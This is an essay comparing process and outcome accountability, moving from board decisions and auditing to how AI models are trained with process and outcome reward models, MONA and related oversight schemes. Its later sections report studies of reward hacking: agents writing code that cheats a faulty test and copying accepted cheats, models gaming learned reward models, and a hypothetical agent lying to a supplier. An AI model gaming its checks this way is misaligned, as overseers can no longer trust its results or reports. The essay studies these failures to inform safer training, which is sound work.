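Early experiments favored process accountability. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), asked people to judge the attitudes of others. Those who expected to explain their method were more consistent than those accountable only for accuracy, and their stated probabilities better matched how often they were right. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no advice.

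In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think harder if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, wants accuracy, cares about how people reasoned and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what their audience thinks tend to agree with it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. Tetlock later told the journalist Beck (2017) that accountability nearly always affects decisions, but not always for the better.

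Accountability may not help even a careful thinker. According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, it reduces a bias only if the bias arises because people overlook information or don't pay attention to their own reasoning. People may also shape their reasoning to suit their audience. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising staff, describes how account managers who must justify a choice lean towards numbers, because their supervisors like numbers, while creative staff lean towards personal judgment.

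De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, tested whether process accountability helps with every kind of judgment. As de Langhe describes in his doctoral thesis, *Contingencies*, 131 students guessed the popularity of simple phones for elderly people, learning the answer after each of 120 guesses. The phones differed in color, shape and number of buttons. For some students, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity. For the others, the effect of each feature depended on the rest, so a phone could score 7 with the right mixture of features but scored only 1 with all of them or none.

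When the features added up, students who expected an interview about their method made smaller errors than students who would answer for their accuracy. When the features interacted, the two groups did equally well. A second experiment with 87 students gave the same pattern. When the features added up, the average error on a scale from 0 to 10 was 2.46 under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability. The benefit went mainly to students who did poorly on a test of abstract reasoning. De Langhe argues that expecting to justify a judgment makes people look for rules they can state, which helps only if such a rule exists.

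Neither experiment included students who faced no accountability, so the gap may have arisen because outcome accountability did harm. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) included such a group. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous invented bugs were. In the first experiment, some had to explain 20 of their 250 estimates well enough for a stranger to reproduce them. Having to explain changed neither their accuracy nor their strategy, whether or not the task had a simple rule. It only made them less confident in the estimates they explained.

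### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer experiment in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 volunteers could forecast the answers to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by a certain date. All of them took a 90-minute course in forecasting guidelines, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to be accountable for their process, their results or both.

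Forecasters in the process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half the score measured behavior that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments: how often they updated their forecasts, how many links they put in their explanations, how many news stories they opened and how many main comments they wrote. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the explanations. Chang and colleagues promised the process group that bad luck would not lower their scores. The outcome group received scores for accuracy alone, and the mixed group received both scores, weighted equally.

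The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast, where lower is better. This version of the score adds the squared errors for every possible answer, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The last column shows how often reading a comment led people to change their forecast.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
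| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |

The outcome group was the most accurate, and the process group was the most persuasive. Individual forecasters in these two groups did about equally well on early questions, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones. Individuals in the mixed group did as well as those in the outcome group throughout. A separate group with no accountability did worst, scoring 0.41, but Chang and colleagues had recruited its members differently and given them no training.

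When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group's comments they had read. The process group's comments therefore helped readers more only because they changed readers' minds more often. According to the paper's online appendix, these comments were rated more useful largely because they were longer and applied more of the guidelines.

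### Why the results differ

Chang and colleagues think the setting explains why outcome accountability did so well. The forecasters had ten months to learn from their results and change their methods. Guidelines reflect what worked in the past. Forecasters who answer for results can drop a guideline when it stops working, but those who answer for process have less reason to notice that it has. Most earlier experiments lasted a single session and used tasks in which the right method didn't change.

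Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because de Langhe's students also learned the answer after every guess. The formula behind the phones stayed the same, though, so a student who found a good rule could keep using it. Boards face changing conditions too, but a board that buys one supplier in ten years gets very little of the feedback that helped the forecasters.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) points out that laboratory participants who have to justify their process usually don't know what the experimenter considers a good one. They have to prepare for any question, which encourages thorough thinking. But employees usually know which steps their employer wants, so they can do only those steps.

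The tournament doesn't show that every process standard would do worse. Among forecasters judged on results, those who had taken the course were no more accurate as a group than those who hadn't, although similar training had helped in earlier years. Chang and colleagues may therefore have held the process group to guidelines that could no longer improve accuracy much. A sample letter to the process group in the *Appendix* also begins by stating that they will be judged on accuracy, and then describes the process scores. If it was sent in that form, it may have confused some of them.

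*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) pooled nine experiments and found no overall difference in performance between process and outcome accountability. Process accountability did better on the three tasks the paper classed as simple, and outcome accountability did better on the six it classed as complex. But results varied widely within both sets. The classification is also debatable, because it counts de Langhe's phone task as complex even though process accountability helped in an additive version of that task.

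*Understanding missed nursing care through felt accountability focus and task complexity* (Suliman, Drach-Zahavy and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern among 105 hospital nurses, surveyed after three shifts each. Nurses who felt more answerable for results reported missing less care when the work was simple, while those who felt more answerable for their decisions reported missing less when it was complex. The nurses rated both their own work and how accountable they felt, so this is weak evidence of cause and effect. Still, a task's complexity doesn't seem to be a reliable guide to which kind of accountability suits it.

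Accountability may also affect people less at work than in experiments. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* reports a trial in a company where 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees. It found no evidence that making managers accountable narrowed the gap between the ratings of white and minority employees, although similar wording did change people's decisions in an online experiment.

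### How a required step becomes empty

Box-ticking means carrying out and recording required steps without the judgment that made those steps worth requiring. It usually starts with a sensible observation, such as a reviewer noticing that careful boards tend to commission valuations. Because a valuation is easier to see than judgment, the reviewer starts to reward boards that have one. Boards without much judgment can then earn the same reward by buying a valuation.

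Suppose that half of all boards are careful, and that 80% of careful boards and 20% of careless ones commission a valuation before any court asks about it. A judge who sees a valuation can then be 80% confident that the board was careful. Once courts reward valuations, all the careful boards and 90% of the careless ones commission them, and a judge who sees one can be only 53% confident. A missing valuation now shows that a board was careless, but only 10% of careless boards lack one.

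In half of the tournament's process score, Chang and colleagues gave points for links because they had found that accurate forecasters put more of them in their explanations. But a forecaster can add links without reading the pages. Chang and colleagues described the scoring only in general terms, which made it harder to game. An AI model whose developers reward reasoning that looks careful could also learn to make its reasoning look careful without taking more care.

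The *Appendix* includes a test for "ritualistic box checking". Forecasters reported which of ten guidelines they had applied to each forecast. Those who ticked more boxes were more accurate, to about the same degree in every group. If they had ticked the boxes without thinking, their ticks should have had no connection with their accuracy. But at any given number of ticks, the process group was less accurate than the outcome group. According to the regression, a process forecaster would have needed about two and a half more ticks per comment to make up the difference, and the average was only 1.6. Another possible explanation for the connection between ticks and accuracy is that keen forecasters both ticked more boxes and forecast better.

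People have good reasons to tick boxes. Patil and colleagues explain that if a decision goes wrong, the person who made it can defend themselves by saying they followed standard procedures. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses American intelligence analysts, whose official standards mostly concern process, such as describing how reliable their sources are. Critics of such standards worry that analysts will focus on convincing superiors of their rigor instead of understanding the world, and that agencies will put up "Potemkin-village facades" to deflect awkward questions.

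People can also manipulate results. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company as a whole.

The danger people worry about seems to depend on whom they trust. Patil and colleagues describe a study in which American liberals tended to want strict outcome accountability for corporate managers who implement equal opportunity laws, while conservatives wanted it for public school teachers. When participants learned that teachers had responded to outcome accountability by altering test scores, liberals mostly blamed the accountability system, while conservatives saw it as confirming their view of public schools. Courts also make deference depend on trust, but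 they use the more definite test of whether the directors had a conflict of interest.

### What boards bought after *Van Gorkom*

In *Van Gorkom*, the court faulted Trans Union's directors for approving a sale without a valuation, and critics soon complained that the ruling would produce paperwork. Fischel, in *The Business Judgment Rule and the Trans Union Case* (1985), called the ruling one of the worst in the history of corporate law. He expected boards to respond by buying fairness opinions, letters in which an investment bank or other adviser states that the price of a deal is fair. He thought these letters were expensive and would gain shareholders almost nothing. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, in *Trans Union Reconsidered* (1988), argued that the case was really about takeovers, but they also doubted that outside opinions would help shareholders much.

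The court had expressly said that directors didn't need an outside valuation. A cautious lawyer would still recommend one, because it protects the directors at the company's expense. The bank providing the valuation often has a reason to approve the price, since much of its fee may depend on the deal going through. A company secretary can likewise record a long and thorough discussion in the minutes even if nobody asked a difficult question.

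Later evidence gives the critics some support. Darren Kisgen, Jun Qian and Weihong Song, in *Are Fairness Opinions Fair?* (2009), found that 80% of target companies and 37% of buyers obtained fairness opinions. Opinions for the target had no significant effect on the deal. Buyers with an opinion paid a smaller premium over the market price, so getting one may have helped some of them bargain, but their shares did worse when they announced the deal. However, boards may have sought opinions mainly for deals they already expected shareholders to dislike.

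### Reviewers who accept the paperwork

Box-ticking works only if reviewers accept it, and they often have little choice. Michael Power, an accounting professor, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't watch all the work, so they mostly check an organization's own system for checking itself. Power saw two ways this can go wrong. An organization may set up an office to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, or the audit may start to shape how staff work, so that they neglect whatever it doesn't measure.

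The law can give companies a reason to pay for compliance programs that don't work. American companies may face lower penalties for wrongdoing if they have such programs, which typically include a code of conduct, training and a hotline. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that these programs reduce misconduct and argued that companies can use them as window dressing. Shareholders then pay for an ineffective program, and the lower penalties do less to deter the company from breaking the law.

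Judges may also come to treat the paperwork as proof of compliance. *When Organizations Rule* (Lauren Edelman and colleagues, 2011) examines a large sample of federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges increasingly took grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies as signs that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had largely developed these procedures themselves, so they helped set the standard that courts then applied to them.

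Box-ticking can also be deadly. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence. A safety case is a set of documents that should identify what could go seriously wrong with an aircraft and show that the risks are acceptable. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had completed the work. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have uncovered the danger and prevented the crash.

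### When paperwork helps

Required steps can make people notice things they would otherwise miss. Alex Haynes and colleagues, in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), studied eight hospitals that introduced a checklist for operations. Surgical teams had to confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

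Ontario later made hospitals report publicly whether they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared death rates at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted one. The rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant. Neither study had a control group, so other changes may have affected the results. But the checklist may also have worked better in the first eight hospitals because they had joined a research project and had local staff promoting it, while many in Ontario may have adopted it mainly because they had to.

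A requirement can also give people an excuse to ask an awkward question. If Trans Union's directors had needed a written valuation, someone would have had to explain the price to them. Some careless boards that buy a valuation only to satisfy a court will still read it.

Reviewers can also compare the record with what people did. In *Kahn v. Tremont* (1997), a company was buying shares from another company with the same controlling shareholder. The buyer appointed a committee of three outside directors to negotiate, with its own legal and financial advisers, which was formally the right procedure. The Delaware Supreme Court found that two of the directors had left most of the work to the third, who had earned substantial consulting fees from companies connected with the controlling shareholder. The advisers had ties to such companies too. The court therefore gave the defendants no credit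 for using a committee. But these facts were established only through a trial, which reviewers who defer to process are usually trying to avoid.

### Signs of a ritual process

A reviewer can rarely observe judgment directly, but a working process should sometimes change a decision. Suppose a board that reviews purchases properly would reject one in ten. The chance that such a board would approve 50 in a row is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. A board with that record is either proposing unusually good purchases or not reviewing them properly. The reviewer should also count purchases that went ahead at a lower price or with extra conditions, because a board can improve a deal without rejecting it.

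The dates on the documents matter too, because a valuation commissioned after the directors have settled on a price can do little except justify it. If people thought about a decision, their notes usually contain details that wouldn't fit any other decision, along with objections and what they did about them. A file that rates every risk as low, in the same words as last year's file, suggests that nobody examined the risks. So does a long list of problems that stay open while the project goes ahead, as they did with the Nimrod.

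Another test is to ask people to explain their decision without looking at the file. It works best soon after the decision, because people forget, as two members of Disney's compensation committee had by the time of the trial.

An organization that makes many similar decisions can check whether decisions with complete files turn out better than those with thin ones, as the *Appendix* compared ticks with accuracy. If they don't, the required steps may no longer reflect good judgment, or may never have done so. Once everyone completes every step, this comparison is impossible, but head office could drop a step in some randomly chosen stores and see whether the managers there do worse.

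Few organizations remove a step once they have required it, so files tend to grow. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, and he wanted the people who knew the aircraft, not outside contractors, to write them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

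## Rewarding AI models for steps instead of final answers

Developers who train an AI model can reward it for right answers or for sound steps, much the same choice that head office has. Researchers have compared the two mainly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can usually tell whether a step is correct.

### A right answer from two mistakes

Suppose a model has to work out what a grocer pays for 6 crates of pears at $15 each, plus $10 for delivery. It writes:

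1. Six crates cost 6 × $15 = $80.
2. With delivery, that makes $80 + $10 = $100.
3. The grocer pays $100.

The answer is right. But six crates cost $90, and $80 plus $10 is $90, so the model made two mistakes that happened to cancel out.

Developers train an outcome reward model to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. A program can label each training solution as a whole by comparing its final answer with the correct one, so nobody has to read the solutions. The program would label this solution as correct. Developers train a process reward model to predict whether each step is right. The labels usually have to come from people, who would mark step 1 as wrong.

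A trained process reward model gives every step a probability of being correct, and developers combine these into one score by multiplying them or taking the lowest. If the three steps above get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.018 and the lowest is 0.1. For a sound solution whose three steps each get 0.95, the product is 0.86 and the lowest is 0.95. Multiplying estimates the chance that the whole solution is free of mistakes, but it gives long solutions lower scores, so a solution with twenty steps at 0.95 gets only 0.36.

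Developers can then have a model write many solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the model unchanged. They can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### The early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two approaches on school word problems. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate worked solutions that people had written. When each model gave its most common answer from 96 attempts, they did about equally well, with the first getting 23.5% of the problems wrong and the second 22.3%.

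Their reasoning differed more. Human readers found a mistake in 19.8% of the right-answer solutions from the model trained on answers and 11.4% of those from the model trained on worked solutions. These figures are rough, because the readers checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both readers saw lowers the rates to 7.9% and 4.8%.

One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model trained on final answers correctly gave 12, but it wrote in its working that "there are 2 days in a day".

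Uesato and colleagues also built both kinds of reward model. For the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions, using correct solutions for comparison. The outcome reward model was not trained on these labels, but its judgments of individual steps matched them 85% of the time. Those judgments matched the labels it was trained on, which marked final answers right or wrong, only 77% of the time. Recognizing a sound step may be easier for a model than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that the agreement with step labels might not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can earn a high score. For example, an assistant might raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

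*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used harder problems and far more feedback. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. A process reward model trained on these labels then chose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time.

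Lightman and colleagues also tested the reward models on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each. The process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the outcome reward model 63.8%. The most common answer was correct 61.3% of the time.

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller one in which only the type of label varied, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers. Step labels still did better. They attribute this to step labels showing where a mistake is, whereas a wrong final answer shows only that there is one somewhere. They thought the earlier DeepMind study had found similar answer accuracy with both kinds of label because it used so few step labels.

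The scores were never used to train the model that wrote the solutions. A reward model that is good at choosing among finished solutions may not work well for training, because the model being trained could learn to get high scores without solving the problems correctly, which is called reward hacking.

### DeepSeek returns to final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a strong reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained without a process reward model. One reward came from a program that checked the final answers to mathematics problems and ran code against tests. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning in a marked section, but neither reward depended on the content of that reasoning. During training, the first version's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

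For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training procedure compared each one's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The pear solution would get an advantage of about 1.7, so training would reinforce its two mistakes along with the rest of the solution. Over thousands of problems, the effect of such lucky solutions should mostly average out, because bad arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer.

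DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gave several reasons for setting them aside. It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether an unfinished piece of reasoning is correct. Models didn't label steps well enough, and there were too many for people to label. DeepSeek also found that a model in training exploits a learned reward model, so developers must keep retraining the reward model, which takes considerable resources. For that reason, it avoided learned outcome reward models on reasoning tasks too. It also suspected that holding a model to human patterns of reasoning would stop it from finding better ones.

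DeepSeek's finding is compatible with that of Lightman and colleagues, who had tested process reward models on ranking finished solutions. DeepSeek accepted that the models are good at this. It also still judged reasoning when making the final model safer, using a learned reward model that read the whole response, including the reasoning.

More recent papers also warn about exploitation. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that process reward models learn from imperfect labels, and that a model trained directly on their scores can learn to raise those scores without improving its reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that adding a process reward model brings back the kind of learned, opaque judge that automatic answer checking had removed. The model in training is then like a manager who knows what the auditor looks for in a file and can write the file to match.

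### What a model learns from final answers

Training on final answers can leave a weakness that ordinary tests don't reveal. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on 472 mathematics problems and then changed the rules. For example, a problem might say that addition now comes before multiplication, so 2 + 3 × 4 would equal 20 instead of 14.

With the usual rules, a version of Qwen 7B trained on outcomes solved 79.2% of the problems, and a version trained on step feedback solved 81.1%. With the changed rules, accuracy dropped by 35.6 percentage points for the outcome-trained version and by 7.7 for the step-trained version. The outcome-trained models often restated the new rule and then calculated by the old one.

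Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. On ordinary problems, applying the familiar rules earns as much reward as working from the rules in the question, and it is easier to learn. More problems of the same kind wouldn't help, because the shortcut would work on them too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test is artificial and that much larger models might behave differently. But a company that deploys an AI agent might well care how it behaves when conditions change, and a record of right answers under the old conditions may not help much in predicting that.

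A common way to get step feedback more cheaply is to have a model complete an unfinished solution many times, then score the last step of the unfinished solution by how often the final answer is right. This can give a wrong step a good score, because a model that continues from "6 × $15 = $80" may correct the mistake.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to train a model to judge solutions, without people labeling the steps. The model read a solution, reasoned about it, labeled every step and then predicted whether the solution was right. It earned a reward only if that prediction was correct. A judge that checks the steps carefully should predict the outcome better, so training should reinforce careful checking.

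They tested the judge on ProcessBench, a benchmark that measures how well models can find the first mistake in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. A small Qwen model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after it was trained on just 3,200 solutions. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude 4.7 Opus both scored about 79 without special training. An older Qwen model trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues' study scored 56.5.

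Although the judge got better at finding mistakes, it got only slightly better at choosing between solutions. When picking one of eight, it chose correctly 73.3% of the time, up from 72.8% before the training.

The method depends on a close connection between steps and outcomes. On tasks for AI agents, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because it left something out or gathered too little evidence, in which case there may be no clearly wrong step. A judge can also learn a shortcut of its own. One older model kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its judgments of steps got worse.

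### When rewarding steps still gives the best result

Even accurate step scores can lead an agent to a worse result. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state exactly when this can't happen. At every point in a task, any action that earns the highest total process reward must also be one that leads to the best expected outcome. In symbols, where h is everything that has happened so far,

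A<sub>process</sub>(h) ⊆ A<sub>outcome</sub>(h) for every h

Each A is the set of best actions by that measure, assuming the agent also makes the best choices afterwards. The two rewards can differ widely in size, as long as the process reward never ranks a worse action first or tied for first. In a tie, an agent that maximizes process reward might choose either action.

Suppose the food company's agent is investigating the supplier and has time for one inquiry before making a recommendation. It can search the news or ask to see the contract with the supplier's main customer. A process reward model scores the inquiry and then the agent's analysis based on it.

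| Action | Score for the inquiry | Score for the analysis | Chance of a right recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the news | 0.6 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Ask for the contract | 0.4 | 0.5 | 90% |

If the agent gets credit only for the inquiry, searching the news scores higher than asking for the contract, so the condition fails. Training on the step score then teaches the agent to search the news instead, and it is right less often. If the analysis counts in full, asking for the contract scores 0.9 and searching the news scores 0.8, so the condition holds. If the analysis counts with a weight w between 0 and 1, asking for the contract scores higher when 0.4 + 0.5w is greater than 0.6 + 0.2w, which means that w must be above two-thirds.

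Wu and colleagues found a similar switch in an experiment. Their model had to identify a hidden target by calling tools that cost money, in a task simple enough for them to calculate the best strategy. A model rewarded for its final result came close to that strategy, while one rewarded for the immediate progress of each step behaved more like a planner that looks only one step ahead. As the researchers increased the weight given to later progress when crediting each action, the model switched from one-step planning to the near-best strategy at a weight between 0.5 and 0.7. The condition held in all of their test cases once the weight reached about 0.95.

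Developers who already have a good outcome reward can guarantee the condition. They add reward whenever a running estimate of progress rises, subtract reward whenever it falls, and reset the estimate to zero at the end. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5. If a news search raises it to 0.9, the agent gains 0.4 and later loses 0.9 at the reset. If the contract raises it to 0.7, the agent gains 0.2 and later loses 0.7. Both total −0.5, so the added rewards give feedback along the way without favoring either action overall.

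Without a good outcome reward, developers have the same problem as the lawmaker in Bratton and Sepe's process model. To check the condition, developers have to know which actions lead to the best outcomes, and if they knew that, they would need step scores less. Wu and colleagues used small tasks and step scores they had designed themselves, so their experiments don't show how often a learned reward model's scores would fail the condition.

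### Accepting a result without asking how

Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what AI agents do when the measure is faulty. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests, so it rejected all honest work and accepted the cheating.

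Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others could see a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record contained a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Even without an example, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone and read that the check would accept code that passed the visible tests.

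Nobody was training these agents, so the acceptances didn't change their weights. The agents seem to have treated an acceptance as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning as a reason to cheat. They also learned from the record how to pass the faulty test, which would explain why stricter review helped only partly. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the check had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

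Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used one OpenAI model for most of them. The pattern also appeared in the other OpenAI models and in two open ones, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it also passes hidden tests. That would still be outcome review, but with a measure that is harder to cheat. The careless board that made $20 million did get a good outcome, because the business it bought was worth more than it paid, whereas these agents' programs passed the check even though they were wrong.

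### Merits review, one step at a time

Process supervision differs from the process review that courts carry out, despite the similar names. A person labeling the pear solution decides whether 6 × 15 is 80. A court would call that merits review, because the person is judging whether the step is correct. In process review, a court would consider whether the model had read the whole problem and checked its multiplication. A model that did both and still wrote $80 would pass.

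If the food company's careful board misjudged the odds and overpaid, an accurate process reward model would give the decision a low score for the mistake, while a Delaware court would let the decision stand. But courts also look for what directors failed to do, such as asking how Van Gorkom had arrived at $55 a share. A reward model that scores only the written steps can easily miss such an omission, and if it multiplies the scores, a record with fewer steps tends to score higher.

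Lightman and colleagues also gave their labelers the correct final answer, to help them clear up their own misunderstandings. Knowing the answer is unlikely to do much harm in arithmetic, since 6 × 15 is 90 whatever the answer to the problem. It could do much more harm if the labelers were judging an agent's purchase and knew that the customer had later gone bankrupt.

In mathematics, labelers have a theory that settles whether a step was right. Bratton and Sepe say judges lack such a theory, and most of an agent's decisions lack one too. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* observes that developers who want to score an agent's actions have to estimate how good each one was from what eventually happened. If they score the decision to ask for a contract by how often such requests led to profitable purchases, for example, they are judging steps by their outcomes. To avoid that, someone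 has to judge the step on its own merits, preferably before the result is known.

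## Training AI on approval given before the results are known

Developers can have an overseer judge an agent's proposed actions before anyone carries them out, then train the agent on those judgments and never on the later results. This is the form of process supervision closest to the business judgment rule. A court applying the rule has to disregard what it knows about how a decision turned out, whereas the overseer doesn't know yet.

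### Why train without results

Ought describes a compromise between training an adviser on business returns and training it on what a supervisor approves beforehand. The adviser imitates choices that people made in advance. It uses long-term results only to pick among actions that look about equally good, and even then it uses predicted results rather than actual ones.

People often trust work without having seen results from anything like it. Ought's example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

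Ought gives two arguments for training AI this way. The first is that some results arrive too late to learn from. Developers can quickly measure whether a video kept someone watching, but they can't wait 30 years to find out whether a model gave good advice on vaccines. If they train only on results, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, and Ought wants it to help with policy and long-range planning too. For that, developers have to break a long task into short pieces that a person can judge. If someone is wondering whether to take iron supplements, the pieces might include finding the studies, checking which were randomized trials, and asking whether the participants resembled that person.

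The other argument is that AI systems will game measures of results. Most measures can't fully distinguish what is good from what only seems good. Ought expects that a capable system will eventually tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that earns a higher score than doing the job.

Ought also saw strong pressure to train on outcomes. Once developers can measure a system's overall success, they can nearly always improve its score by training the whole system on that measure. Computer vision and language processing had both adopted this approach by 2022, when Ought published its essay, and DeepSeek's later choice to reward final answers fits the pattern.

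### Think, propose, stop

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a version that he credits mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, reconstructed it after a long exchange with him. It works like this:

1. The agent thinks in isolation. It may use a saved copy of the internet, but it can't send anything out or talk to anyone. It can think for hours, and nobody has to read its reasoning.
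2. The agent proposes an action, such as sending a particular email.
3. Usually a person or a simple program carries out the action, and the agent starts thinking about the next one. Occasionally the developers pause the agent first, and an auditor rates the proposal, perhaps against some alternatives.
4. The developers use the rating to adjust the model, but they reinforce or discourage only the thinking it has done since its previous action.

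Suppose the food company's agent emails a supplier and falsely claims that a rival has offered a lower price. The supplier lowers its price, and the company saves money. If developers trained the agent on savings, they would make such lies more likely without noticing any of them. Under Karnofsky's scheme, an auditor might still approve the email by mistake, but the savings can't increase the reward.

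The scheme is meant to prevent a gradual process in which an AI does something slightly harmful that works, training reinforces it, and the AI becomes bolder and better at hiding it. Byrnes agrees that the scheme would largely prevent this. The scheme isn't designed to stop an AI that behaves perfectly throughout training and turns against people later.

### The objective in formulas

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested essentially the same idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximizes

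r<sub>1</sub> + expected value of (γr<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>3</sub> + …)

Here r<sub>1</sub> is the reward for the action itself, r<sub>2</sub> and r<sub>3</sub> are the rewards for the actions after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. MONA trains the agent to maximize

r<sub>1</sub> + A

where A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The training is short-sighted because it ignores later rewards. The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer looks ahead.

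Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Valid tests earn 1 in total, whether they are easy or thorough. The program then earns 1 if the tests were easy and 0.7 if they were thorough. With γ equal to 1, ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, which gives 2 for easy tests and 1.7 for thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA leaves out the program's reward when it trains the agent to write tests. Both kinds of test then earn 1, so the agent gains nothing by making them easy, even if the overseer never thought of that trick.

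Farquhar and colleagues call the trick multi-step reward hacking, because it increases the agent's reward only when the agent combines at least two steps. Scoring every step doesn't prevent it if later scores still count towards earlier actions.

An agent that ignores later scores can miss the more useful step, as the food company's agent did when it searched the news instead of asking for the contract. MONA therefore needs an overseer who sees in advance that the contract will be more useful and gives the request for it a higher score.

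### Easy tests, loan applications and a blocked camera

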